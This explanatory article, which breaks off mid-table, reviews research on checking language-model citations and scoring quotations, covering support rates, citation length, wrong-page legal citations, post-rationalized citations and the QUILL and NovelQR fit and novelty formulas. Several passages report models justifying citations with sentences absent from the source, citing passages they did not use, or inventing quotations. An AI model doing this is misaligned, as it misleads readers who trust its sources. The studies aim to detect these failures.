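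Long claims have more details to support. Among claims with a verified quotation, 52% of claude-opus-5's have at least 35 words, compared with 29% of gpt-5.4's. But length explains little of the gap between their overall support rates, which are 37.8% for claude-opus-5 and 76.9% for gpt-5.4. If claude-opus-5 had gpt-5.4's mix of lengths but kept its own support rate in each of the study's three length bands, its overall rate would rise only to 44.5%.

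The original prompt explains some of the rest. It asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage", and a model that obeys may cut off the evidence for a detail. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that asked for a passage supporting every point of the claim. The certified rate rose to 54.0% for claude-opus-5 and 88.2% for gpt-5.4, and quotations across all models became 27% longer on average. The certified rate fell only for gpt-4.1-mini, which supplied fewer citations and fewer verified quotations under the new prompt.

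The recovery test checks whether the missing evidence was available. A judge model receives the claim and all the guideline sections that the answering model read, and copies a passage that contains the missing detail. A program then confirms that the passage is verbatim. For claude-opus-5, the test recovered 316 of 345 partially supported claims with unsupported additions. Together with the 244 certified claims, that makes 560 of 658 claims, or 85.1%.

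The program can confirm that a recovered passage exists, but only the judge decides whether it fills the gap, so a lenient judge would make the recovered rate too high. The difference between 37.1% and 85.1% still matters for fixing the system, because a model that invents clinical details needs better answers, while one whose details are in the guideline needs longer or better-chosen quotations.

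The questions were favourable to the models because the researchers wrote each one from a guideline section that contained the answer. A passage can also support a claim that is clinically wrong if the guideline is out of date.

### How much text to cite

Longer citations might help if short quotations cut off evidence, but they give the reader more text to search. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied citation length while keeping the source unchanged in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*. They gave four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters the complete documents for 585 questions, divided into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The models answered the questions and cited blocks by number.

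A judge model scored the share of cited blocks that were relevant (precision) and whether all the cited blocks together supported the statement (recall, with half credit for partial support). Wang and colleagues combined the two into

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The comparison covered only statements that cited similar amounts of text, such as 8 to 15 sentences in total. The shortest blocks scored highest in none of the 16 combinations of model and amount of text, while blocks of four or eight sentences scored highest in 12. ALCE's 100-word passages are about this long, at roughly five sentences.

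A single cited sentence may not support a claim, even when the claim is correct. In one example, a model correctly stated a family relationship and cited a sentence that named the person, Alberic III, but the relationship was in the next two sentences. A block containing all three sentences supported the answer.

Some of the measured improvement, however, comes from the scoring, which counts a block as relevant if any part of it is relevant. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences and every second one is relevant. Their precision is 50% when they are scored as single sentences but 100% when they are scored as two blocks of four, although the reader receives the same text.

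The comparison may also involve different kinds of statement. Among statements that cite 8 to 15 sentences in total, Llama-70B's F1 rises from 0.372 with single-sentence citations to 0.667 with blocks of eight. Only one block of eight fits into that range, whereas the statements with single-sentence citations had almost ten each. A statement that needs ten separate sentences is probably harder to support than one that needs a single block.

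Recall gives better evidence because the judge reads all the cited text together and the number of blocks cannot inflate the result. In 15 of the 16 combinations, recall peaked at a block length shorter than the longest available, so very long citations seem to hurt. In the two largest models, it peaked at eight sentences when the total was 16 to 31, which suggests that very short citations also hurt, though probably less than F1 implies.

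Changing the block length can reverse the ranking of two models. Among statements that cite 16 to 31 sentences, Llama-8B leads GPT-OSS-120B by 0.536 to 0.393 with two-sentence blocks, but trails it by 0.547 to 0.694 with four-sentence blocks. The best length also varied by task. For Llama-70B in the same range, it was 4 sentences for questions that combine facts from several documents and 16 for summaries of government reports. Answer correctness changed little at the lengths that gave the best citations, by between −2.3% and +4.4%.

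Wang and colleagues did not test whether people check shorter citations more quickly or accurately, which was the original reason for preferring them. An evaluator can avoid choosing a single length by judging the quotation first and then the paragraph around it. If only the paragraph supports the claim, the model has found the right paragraph but quoted too little of it.

### The right case but the wrong page

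Legal citations often name an exact page, so they can be used to test whether a checker reads the passage or only recognises its topic. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took about 2,000 citations from American court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, and altered some of them. The easiest alteration to detect replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document. The hardest changed only the page number. The checker received the paragraph with the citation marked and the text of the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the statement.

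Across 14 model configurations, the checkers caught 93 to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37 to 61% of the wrong pages in opinions and 52 to 83% in briefs. A different page from the same case usually concerns the same dispute and uses the same legal terms, and the checkers often accepted it as support.

In one opinion, a citation supports a quotation about reading statements in their context. Verma replaced the correct page, 364, with page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and justified it with a sentence that does not appear on the page. For about two thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 similarly claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" the point, which could easily convince a person who reads only the explanation.

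Verma then changed the prompt to instruct the checker to look for any quoted words on the page, require support for the specific claim and not just a related topic, and not attribute to the page anything it does not contain. Verma also added an example of a wrong page from the right case. The table shows the results for wrong pages before and after this change, along with false alarms (valid citations that the checker rejected).

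| Checker | Opinions: errors caught | Opinions: false alarms | Briefs: errors caught | Briefs: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% | 82.0% → 89.0% | 14.4% → 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% | 54.0% → 77.3% | 5.4% → 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% → 67.7% | 11.0% → 13.7% | 82.7% → 89.2% | 11.9% → 19.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% | 74.8% → 91.0% | 12.0% → 36.7% |
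| GPT-4o | 60.6% → 77.5% | 34.9% → 49.3% | 79.6% → 89.0% | 50.8% → 59.4% |

Verma concludes that the prompt made the checkers more sceptical but not more selective. This is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarms increased more than its detections, but not of Claude Opus 4.6. On opinions, Claude Opus 4.6's detection rate rose by 15 percentage points and its false alarm rate by one. Detection on opinions rose by more points than false alarms in 13 of the 14 configurations.

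Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common the errors are. If one citation in twenty pointed to the wrong page, the new prompt would change the share of flags that were correct on opinions from 32% to 35% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 19% to 16% for GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

Searching for quoted words takes less computation than asking a model to judge the citation. When the altered citation included a quotation and GPT-5 missed the error, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search could have flagged most of those citations before a model judged them, if it allowed for the small changes that lawyers mark with brackets and ellipses.

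Some altered citations may still support the claim, because a neighbouring page may repeat the point. Three legal analysts each labelled a small sample, and their answers matched the expected labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be correct, but the difference between the results for unrelated cases and wrong pages is too large for this to explain.

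### Whether the model used the source

As the experiment with altered dates showed, a model can answer from memory and still cite a passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their example, a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds the same fact in a retrieved document and cites it.

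Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. ALCE tests only whether the document supports the statement. In Wallat and colleagues' experiment, up to 57% of the citations were reported to be post-rationalized, meaning that the model added a supporting document to a statement it had not drawn from that document.

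*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with a control. A model answered a question from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence of its answer. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from one of those sentences into a passage that the sentence did not cite, and asked the question again. If the citation moved to the altered passage, the model was probably matching words instead of citing the passage it used.

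In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

The control measures how often the model would have cited the passage without the added words. When the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, 79 to 90% of the answers cited it afterwards. These rates are not strong evidence of post-rationalization, because the rate without the planted words was 100%. For passages that the sentence had not cited, the control rate was zero, so the planted words caused the whole effect. The citation moved for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the sentences on three sets of Wikipedia-based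 questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages.

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, although pooling the three sets gives 12.9%, closer to one in eight. They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None was clearly more faithful than the original, but the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about seven points, so the agents may have been slightly more faithful.

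These percentages measure how easily shared words can redirect a citation, so they may overstate or understate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. A model may have used the Ledger article the first time and still moved its citation after the change. Another may have answered from memory and kept its citation because the original passage remained the best match. All four models had only seven billion parameters.

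A more direct method is to change the evidence and see whether the claim changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) scores the influence of a source by removing it and checking whether the answer or the citations change. It reports this score separately from whether the answer is correct and whether the model cited the expected documents. Removal can miss a source's influence in two cases. If two passages contain the same fact, the model can use either, so removing one may change nothing. The model may also answer from memory once the passage is gone, even if it relied on the passage before.

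Replacing the fact everywhere in the retrieved text, as in the experiment with altered dates, avoids both problems, provided the false fact is plausible. The evaluator should also repeat the unaltered question several times, because a model whose answers vary at random could otherwise appear to respond to the change.

A reader who wants to verify one claim only needs the cited passage to support it. Faithfulness, meaning that the model based its answer on the passage, matters more to a hospital that updates its guidelines and expects the system to follow them. A model that answers from memory may cite the old guideline correctly, then keep recommending the old dose after a new guideline replaces it.

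## Scoring how well a quotation fits the text around it

Writers often use a quotation to illustrate a point rather than prove it. An essay about a village that rebuilt its school after a flood might end with Mandela's sentence about education. Many readers would consider the quotation apt, but an entailment model would detect no support because nothing in the essay follows from it. Scoring such quotations therefore requires a measure of contextual fit.

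Fit requires more than a shared topic. Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed people about the ideal quotation, told their annotators that a good one should relate to the passage's main idea, match its tone and add something beyond a shallow paraphrase. Their instructions for the judge model include an example that pairs a passage about how leaders should communicate in a crisis with a popular saying that a leader knows the way, goes the way and shows the way. The saying gets only 3 out of 5 because it is about leadership in general and doesn't address crises.

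### Predicting the text after the quotation

QUILL measures fit indirectly, by how easily a language model predicts the text once the quotation is in place. If $c_l$ is the text before the quotation *q* and $c_r$ the text after it, the two perplexities are

$$\mathrm{PPL}_m = \mathrm{PPL}(c_r \mid c_l, q) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{PPL}_f = \mathrm{PPL}(c_l, q, c_r)$$

The first score measures semantic matching. The scoring model reads everything up to the end of the quotation, but only its predictions of the text after it count. The second score measures fluency and covers the whole passage, including the quotation.

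One of QUILL's passages is about Georg Cantor, the mathematician who founded set theory. After the gap where the quotation belongs, the passage explains that the quotation stresses finding new questions over solving old ones. A quotation about the art of asking questions should make that explanation easier to predict than one that calls mathematics the queen of the sciences, even though the second also fits the topic.

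The method suits passages like this, in which the writer goes on to discuss the quotation. If the writer changes the subject, even an ideal quotation may barely affect the perplexity, and if the quotation ends the text, there is no later text to predict. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only contexts with clear links between the text before and after the quotation.

In those contexts, the perplexity of the following text gives some information about how well a quotation fits. When Xiao and colleagues ranked candidate quotations by this perplexity alone, the right one came first in 34% of cases, compared with 13% without reranking and 43% when GPT-4o ranked the candidates.

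### From perplexity to a score

Perplexity has no upper limit, so QUILL converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with a falling S-shaped curve:

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,k(\mathrm{PPL} - \mu)}}$$

Here μ is the mean perplexity, which always scores 0.5, and *k* sets the steepness of the curve. For semantic matching, μ is 35.243 and *k* is 0.053. For a perplexity of 20, the exponent is 0.053 × (20 − 35.243), or −0.808, and the score is 1 / (1 + 0.446), or 0.69. The table also shows the scores with *k* doubled.

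| Perplexity of the following text | Score with the published slope | Score with double the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 60 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The highest possible score with the published slope is 0.86, because perplexity cannot fall below 1, its value when a quotation makes every following word certain.

The curve is this flat because of the formula for the slope:

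$$k = \frac{\ln 9}{Q_{95} - Q_5}$$

$Q_5$ and $Q_{95}$ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the cases' perplexities. The score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as *k*(PPL − μ) rises from −ln 9 to ln 9, a span of 2 ln 9. Xiao and colleagues write that ln 9 corresponds to this part of the curve, but it covers only half of it.

If the two percentiles lie equally far from the mean, the published formula puts each of them half of ln 9, or ln 3, from the centre of the curve. Their scores are then 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75 and 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, so the middle 90% of cases would score between 0.25 and 0.75, which is half of the scale. If the percentiles lay unevenly around the mean, these cases would cover even less of the scale, because the curve is steepest in the middle.

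The models that Xiao and colleagues tested all averaged between 0.69 and 0.74 on semantic matching and fluency. The flat curve accounts for little of this narrow range. Doubling the slope would raise a matching score of 0.69 to about 0.83 and one of 0.74 to about 0.89, widening the gap only from 0.05 to 0.06. The gap would barely grow because these scores are on the upper part of the curve, which levels off sooner when the slope is steeper.

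The test is a more likely cause. Every model received the same 600 contexts, so for each context the scoring model predicted the same following text, with only a short quotation changed. Averaging over 600 cases hides most of the differences between individual quotations. The slope matters more when an evaluator compares two quotations. Perplexities of 20 and 60 are 0.48 apart on the published scale and would be 0.77 apart with the steeper slope.

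The average scores also suggest that the curve has the wrong centre. If a quotation with the mean perplexity scores 0.5 but the models average about 0.7, most of their quotations probably had perplexities well below the mean, and a few very high values may have pulled the mean up. Centring the curve on the median would keep such values from shifting it and place typical quotations where the curve separates them best.

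The fluency curve has a mean of 16.470 and a slope of 0.500, more than nine times as steep as the matching curve. When perplexity rises from 10 to 20, the matching score falls from 0.79 to 0.69, but the fluency score falls from 0.96 to 0.15. A difference of 0.1 in fluency therefore represents a much smaller change in perplexity than the same difference in matching. If the slope came from the same formula as the matching slope, the middle 90% of whole-passage perplexities were within 4.4 points of each other, which would be surprisingly uniform for Chinese and English texts on subjects from law to everyday life.

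### What else lowers perplexity

Predictable text can also be dull or repetitive. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared several machine-written continuations of a text. A continuation made up of repetitions and another in very simple language had the lowest perplexity. A well-formed continuation that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest.

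*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern in explanations of AI predictions. Explanations that filled in a fixed template had the lowest perplexity but gave little reason for the prediction. According to *Generative Frontiers* (2026), this is why researchers who build text generators now often report word variety alongside perplexity.

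High perplexity can accompany good work. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) analyzed 8,005 conference papers and found that reviewers' ratings rose slightly with perplexity and that award-winning papers had higher perplexity than the rest. This counts against treating low perplexity as a sign of quality, but the correlation with ratings was as low as 0.03, which is too weak to justify preferring odd prose.

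In QUILL, a quotation can raise the matching score just by using the same words as the text that follows, which makes those words easier to predict. A shallow paraphrase that annotators would reject may therefore score well, and so may an invented quotation, since a model can tailor it to the passage. Llama2-7B-Chat had the lowest authenticity score but got 0.73 for matching, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.71. The difference may be due to chance, but a good matching score does not show that a quotation is real.

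The fluency score is also biased towards familiar quotations, because it includes the quotation's own words. Suppose a passage has 60 words before the quotation and 60 after it, all with a perplexity of 18, and the quotation has 15 words. A saying that the scoring model has memorized might have a perplexity of 3, and an unfamiliar one 40. The whole passage then has a perplexity of 14.8 with the familiar saying and 19.7 with the unfamiliar one, and the fluency score drops from 0.70 to 0.17. The matching score is 0.71 for both, because the text after the quotation is equally predictable.

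A single unlikely word also raises perplexity more in a short text than in a long one. If ten words follow the quotation and each has a probability of 0.2, their perplexity is 5. Replacing one of them with a rare surname of probability 0.0001 raises the perplexity to 10.7. In a text of 100 words, the same surname would raise it only to 5.4. *Look It Up* (2026), a study of hidden marks in machine-written text, cites earlier work that found perplexity unreliable as a measure of quality, especially for short texts.

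Passages also differ in how predictable they are before anyone adds a quotation. Imagine a legal passage whose following text has a perplexity of 60 without a quotation and 45 with a well-chosen one, and an everyday passage in which a poor quotation raises the perplexity from 12 to 14. QUILL would give the good quotation 0.37 and the poor one 0.76. This does not distort a comparison of models on the same passages, but it makes the score of a single quotation hard to interpret. An evaluator could measure the improvement instead:

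$$G = \ln \mathrm{PPL}(c_r \mid c_l) - \ln \mathrm{PPL}(c_r \mid c_l, q)$$

A positive *G* means the quotation made the text after it easier to predict. The good quotation scores +0.29 and the poor one −0.15. A quotation could still raise its score by repetition, so a reader or judge model would need to check for that.

### Keeping the scoring models fixed

The constants in QUILL's formulas apply only to the two scoring models that produced the original perplexities. If an evaluator switched to a stronger scoring model that lowered a perplexity from 20 to 15, the matching score would rise from 0.69 to 0.75 without any change to the quotation. This increase is slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst models in the original test.

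The effect on fluency could be much larger. In *Look It Up*, Gemma 4 31B scored texts written by Llama 2 7B. Their median perplexity was 4.22 without a watermark and 9.58 with one that pushed Llama away from its most likely words. QUILL's fluency formula would convert these values to 0.998 and 0.97, so more than doubling the perplexity would barely change the score. The formula would need new constants for that scorer and kind of text.

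Letting each model score its own output would be worse. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) measured perplexity this way and warns against comparing the absolute values across models. It also found that text written by people generally has a higher perplexity than a model's own text, so a model scoring its own fluency could rate a sentence it had invented above a genuine quotation.

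### Comparing meanings instead of words

NovelQR, the system that Zhang and colleagues built after their survey, measures fit without perplexity. A language model first writes a short interpretation of each quotation in the database, using background such as its author and source. For example, it interprets Aristotle's remark that courage is the first human quality because it guarantees the others as meaning that courage makes other virtues possible. The model checks each interpretation up to three times for superficiality, unsupported claims and contradictions. It also labels the quotation's subject, values and main insight.

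When a user supplies a passage, the system interprets that too. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, then converts both interpretations. The match score is

$$S_M = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{h_q \cdot h_c}{\lVert h_q \rVert\,\lVert h_c \rVert} + 1\right)$$

where $h_q$ and $h_c$ are the lists for the quotation and the passage. The fraction, called cosine similarity, is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The system retrieves the 50 quotations whose interpretations are closest to the passage's and removes those whose labels differ too much.

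In one case, a passage describes longing on returning to the city. The older systems, including QUILL, treated it as being about the city and missed the longing. Interpreting the passage first makes this mistake less likely, because the interpretation should mention the longing.

On NovelQR's own test passages, retrieving quotations by their interpretations and labels instead of their text raised the average match rating from 4.15 to 4.50 out of 5. Interpretations alone produced most of that gain, with a rating of 4.45. But the benefit depends heavily on the passages. The next table gives the match ratings on three sets of 100 passages before NovelQR's final ranking step, which also factors in novelty and popularity.

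| Test set | Kind of passage | Retrieval by text | Retrieval by meaning and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuoteR | Literature and philosophy | 3.93 | 3.96 |
| QUILL | Books, interviews and forums | 4.04 | 4.26 |
| NovelQR | Reports, news and student essays | 3.99 | 4.55 |

The gain is more than half a point on NovelQR's own passages but almost nothing on the literary ones.

These ratings may also favour the new method, because GPT-4o was given the written interpretation of each quotation when it rated them. The interpretation can help the judge understand an obscure line, but a wrong one may skew both the retrieval and the ratings in the same way. Annotators checked 1,000 interpretations that had passed the automatic checks and found 41 with a distorted interpretation or distorted labels. A typical error presented a quotation about everyday perseverance as one about wealth and fame. A judge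 that sees only the passage and the quotation would provide a more independent test.

Human choices are better evidence. Three annotators read each of NovelQR's 100 passages with 50 candidate quotations and selected up to three that they considered appropriate and expressive. Retrieval by meaning and labels placed at least one of their choices in its top five for 55% of the passages, compared with 35% for retrieval by text. QUILL did so for 15%, but the candidates came from the other two methods, so QUILL may have proposed suitable quotations that the annotators never saw.

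## Scoring novelty

When several quotations fit a passage equally well, a novelty score ranks the less familiar ones above sayings that every reader already knows. This makes sense if the quotation is meant to make the writing more expressive, but much less sense if it is meant as evidence.

### When writers want a fresh quotation

The people Zhang and colleagues surveyed rated fit above novelty, 9.1 to 7.4. (The paper's later summary gives 7.9 and 7.0.) Given two equally appropriate quotations, 58% leaned towards the less common one and 17% towards the common one. Given a very apt cliché and a novel quotation that felt forced, 62% leaned towards the cliché and 12% towards the novel quotation. People therefore seem to want novelty mainly among quotations that already fit.

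In a smaller experiment, 100 participants filled gaps in short passages with a cliché, an apt but unexpected quotation, or a surprising one that fitted poorly. Of their 1,000 choices, 67% were the apt but unexpected quotation, 18% the cliché and 15% the poor fit. The researchers had decided beforehand which quotations were clichés, so the result depends partly on their judgment. The participants also chose as writers, and readers may have different preferences.

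The preference for novelty varies with the kind of writing. The first column below gives the survey ratings, from 1 for a strong preference for common quotations to 5 for a strong preference for novel ones. The second shows how much the hundred participants wanted a quotation to make a familiar idea feel new.

| Kind of writing | Preference for novelty | Wish to make the familiar feel new |
|---|---|---|
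| Fiction | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Personal essays | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Opinion pieces | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Business reports | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Academic papers | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Legal and policy documents | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Medical information | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The survey found a preference for common quotations only for medical information. The 3.5 for legal documents is surprising, but most respondents worked in education, research or industry, and the question assumed that all the quotations were appropriate. A lawyer usually cites a case to show that courts accept a rule, and the leading case does this better than an obscure one. Similarly, a claim about a drug dose needs the current guideline, however often other writers have cited it. Evaluators should leave novelty out of the score for such claims.

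### QUILL's formula

Xiao and colleagues treat a quotation as novel if its wording is hard to predict and few web pages contain it. They divide its perplexity by the base-10 logarithm of the number of results that the search engine Bing returns for it:

$$N = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(q)}{\log_{10}(\text{search hits})}$$

As with contextual fit, an S-shaped curve then converts the ratio to a score, but this curve rises:

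$$S_n = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.253\,(N - 10.67)}}$$

The value 10.67 is the mean ratio. For example, a famous saying might have a perplexity of 3 and 2.8 million hits, which is about the average number of hits for the English quotations in QUILL's database. The logarithm of the hit count is 6.45, the ratio is 0.47 and the score is 0.07. The table compares this invented case with others.

| Quotation | Perplexity | Hits | Ratio | Score |
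|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous saying | 3 | 2,800,000 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Genuine, plainly worded and rare | 10 | 100 | 5.0 | 0.19 |
| Genuine, oddly worded and widely copied | 40 | 1,000,000 | 6.7 | 0.27 |
| Fabricated, plainly worded | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 0.46 |
| Fabricated, oddly worded | 40 | 10 | 40.0 | 0.999 |
| Fabricated, oddly worded | 40 | 1 | undefined | none |

Both fabrications with ten hits score higher than any of the genuine quotations. With one hit, the logarithm is zero and the formula divides by zero. With no hits, which an exact search for a newly invented sentence should return, the logarithm is undefined. Adding ten to every count would fix the arithmetic, but the oddly worded fabrication would still score more than 0.99. The formula cannot distinguish a little-known quotation from a fabricated one, so an evaluator should score novelty only for quotations that pass the authenticity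 check.

The score also depends on whether the evaluator searches for the exact phrase. A looser search for an invented sentence can return thousands of pages that share only some of its words. With 10,000 such hits, the oddly worded fabrication would score 0.46 instead of 0.999. That lower score would be an accident, because the hit count would no longer measure how widely the quotation circulates.

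Even among genuine quotations, perplexity can outweigh popularity. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand hits to a million only halves the ratio, whereas perplexity can easily differ tenfold between two quotations. The averages for QUILL's database show the effect:

| Part of the database | Average hits | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2,823,499 | 6.8 |
| Modern Chinese | 150,011 | 6.3 |
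| Classical Chinese | 19,017 | 5.0 |

The English quotations have by far the most hits and the highest average novelty. The web contains different amounts of text in each language, and the scoring models may predict one language better than another, so the score is more reliable for comparing quotations within one language. All three averages are well below the mean of 10.67, which suggests that this mean comes from a different set of quotations. A quotation with the English average of 6.8 would score 0.27.

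The formula also ignores the surrounding passage. A proverb about patience gets the same score in an essay about gardening, where readers might expect it, as in a report on computer chips, where it could surprise them.

### Surprise in context

NovelQR measures how the passage changes the predictability of the quotation. For the word at position *t*, a language model calculates one probability, $p_t$, from the earlier words of the quotation alone, and another, $p_{t,C}$, from those words together with the passage *C*. The difference between their logarithms is

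$$R_t = \log p_t - \log p_{t,C}$$

A positive difference means that the passage made the word harder to predict, so the quotation departed from what the passage suggested.

Averaging the differences over all the words underrates quotations with a familiar ending. Suppose a passage tells someone who feels untalented to keep trying. The model would give the words "Genius is one percent" a low probability at that point, but once it has those words, it can predict the rest of the saying almost with certainty. The passage can hardly affect the prediction of those last words, so their differences are close to zero and pull the average down. Zhang and colleagues call this auto-regressive continuation bias, where "auto-regressive" means that a language model predicts each word from the ones before it.

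To reduce the bias, NovelQR gives more weight to the places where predictability changes abruptly:

1. It calculates each word's perplexity without the passage, $1/p_t$.
2. It calculates the change in perplexity from the previous word, and subtracts the change one word earlier. The result, $\delta_t$, is large where the perplexity suddenly jumps or drops.
3. It takes $\log(1 + |\delta_t|)$, which stops one huge jump from dominating the rest.
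4. It rescales these values to run from 0 to 1 within the quotation, then divides them by their sum to get weights $\tilde{w}_t$ that add up to 1.

The novelty score is the weighted sum of the differences:

$$S_N = \sum_t \tilde{w}_t R_t$$

The next table applies the method to the saying about genius, with invented perplexities and differences. It treats each word as one token.

| Word | Perplexity without the passage | Difference $R_t$ | Weight |
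|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | 2,000 | 1.5 | 0% |
| is | 10 | 0.8 | 30% |
| one | 50 | 0.9 | 30% |
| percent | 5 | 0.6 | 18% |
| inspiration | 1.2 | 0 | 15% |
| and | 1.1 | 0 | 6% |
| ninety-nine | 1.1 | 0 | under 1% |
| percent | 1.0 | 0 | under 1% |
| perspiration | 1.0 | 0 | under 1% |

A plain average of the differences is 0.42, while the weighted score is 0.62. The last three words get almost no weight. However, "Genius", the most surprising word, gets none, because the method sets the change at the first word to zero. Zhang and colleagues report that other ways of handling the start of the quotation behave very similarly. The weights also tend to lag behind the surprise, because a drop from a hard-to-predict word to an easy one adds weight to the easy word. This is why "is" gets 30%.

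One example in the study is a passage about workers who spent half a century turning a sandy wasteland into forest. The plain average selected a saying that success is the reward for hard work. Averaging only the first five tokens selected a classical line about a slow horse that covers the distance by persevering. NovelQR's weights selected a line about sowing many seeds of learning and one day having a season of abundance. This last choice is fresher than the first and suits a passage about planting. But another reader might reasonably prefer the line about the horse, because the passage opens by comparing slow and fast steps.

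An irrelevant quotation can also score well, because nothing in the passage leads up to it. To prevent this, NovelQR retrieves quotations by their interpreted meaning and removes poor matches before it scores novelty. An evaluator who used the novelty score alone could reward irrelevant quotations.

### Adding popularity back

NovelQR also uses search hits, but in the opposite direction from QUILL. More hits raise a quotation's total, which discourages the system from choosing something so obscure that readers may not recognise it as a quotation. If *c* is the number of Bing results for the exact phrase, the popularity score is

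$$S_P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{\ln(1 + c) - 10.53}{2.21}$$

Adding one to the count lets the formula work for quotations with no hits. A quotation with no hits scores 0.01, one with 37,000 scores 0.5, and one with 2.8 million scores 0.88. As a test of whether hits reflect what people know, three annotators rated how familiar 200 quotations were. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the popularity score.

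The final score combines novelty, popularity and $S_M$, the match between the interpreted meanings of the quotation and the passage:

$$S = 0.7\,S_N + 0.2\,S_P + 0.1\,S_M$$

Popularity provides only weak protection against fabrications. Going from ten hits to 2.8 million adds about 0.17 to the total score, and an increase of 0.25 in $S_N$ is enough to cancel that. This does little harm in NovelQR because all its candidates come from a database. Anyone using the formula to score quotations that a model generates would still need to check authenticity first.

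Zhang and colleagues chose the weights by trying seven combinations and having GPT-4o rate the selected quotations. The table lists the combinations from best to worst.

| Novelty weight | Popularity weight | Match weight | Average rating | Rated novelty | Rated match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 4.155 | 3.81 | 4.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.150 | 3.80 | 4.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 4.130 | 3.79 | 4.47 |
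| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 4.115 | 3.82 | 4.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.095 | 3.72 | 4.47 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 4.085 | 3.71 | 4.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 4.075 | 3.69 | 4.46 |

The chosen weights beat the runner-up by 0.005 points, and only 0.08 points separate the best combination from the worst. The exact weights therefore matter little here, probably because the earlier steps had already removed most of the unsuitable quotations. They could matter much more if the candidates included irrelevant quotations.

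### How the estimators compare

Zhang and colleagues also replaced their novelty measure with several others and kept the rest of the system unchanged. They tested each version on NovelQR's own 100 passages. The last column gives the share of passages for which the system's top five quotations included one the annotators had chosen.

| Measure | What counts as novel | Rated novelty | Rated match | Annotators' choice in top five |
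|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | Few words shared with the most similar quotation | 3.55 | 4.48 | 50% |
| Embedding distance | A meaning far from that of other quotations | 3.66 | 4.56 | 50% |
| Surprisal | Words that are hard to predict in the passage | 3.66 | 4.31 | 55% |
| KL divergence | A large change in the model's predictions when it reads the passage | 3.48 | 4.39 | 61% |
| Plain average of $R_t$ | Words that the passage makes harder to predict | 3.66 | 4.45 | 63% |
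| Average over the first five tokens | The same, at the start only | 3.68 | 4.48 | 65% |
| NovelQR's weighted score | The same, mainly where predictability changes | 3.81 | 4.50 | 70% |

NovelQR's measure ranks first for novelty and for agreement with the annotators. Adding its weights to surprisal raised agreement from 55% to 62%, which is some evidence that the weights help, but adding them to KL divergence left agreement at 61%.

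The weighted score beat the plain average by only seven passages out of 100, and the average over the first five tokens by five. Changing the scoring model had a larger effect. All the results in the table use Qwen3-8B. With Llama3-8B, the weighted score found an annotator's choice for only 61% of the passages, fewer than the plain average did with Qwen3-8B.

The published confidence intervals also look too narrow. NovelQR's 70% is 35 points higher than the result for simple retrieval by text, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 32 to 39 points for that gain. With 100 passages that each count as a hit or a miss, the interval would be roughly 26 to 44 points even if the new system never did worse on any passage. The gain is still clear with this wider interval, but the small differences between estimators may be due to chance.

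The advantage is greatest on the newest test set, which was built by the same group as QUILL and NovelQR. The next table shows GPT-4o's novelty ratings on all three sets. Each system started with the same retrieved candidates, and "GPT ranking" means a GPT model ordered them.

| Test set | No further ranking | GPT ranking | NovelQR's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuoteR | 3.78 | 3.90 | 3.88 |
| QUILL | 3.63 | 3.77 | 3.79 |
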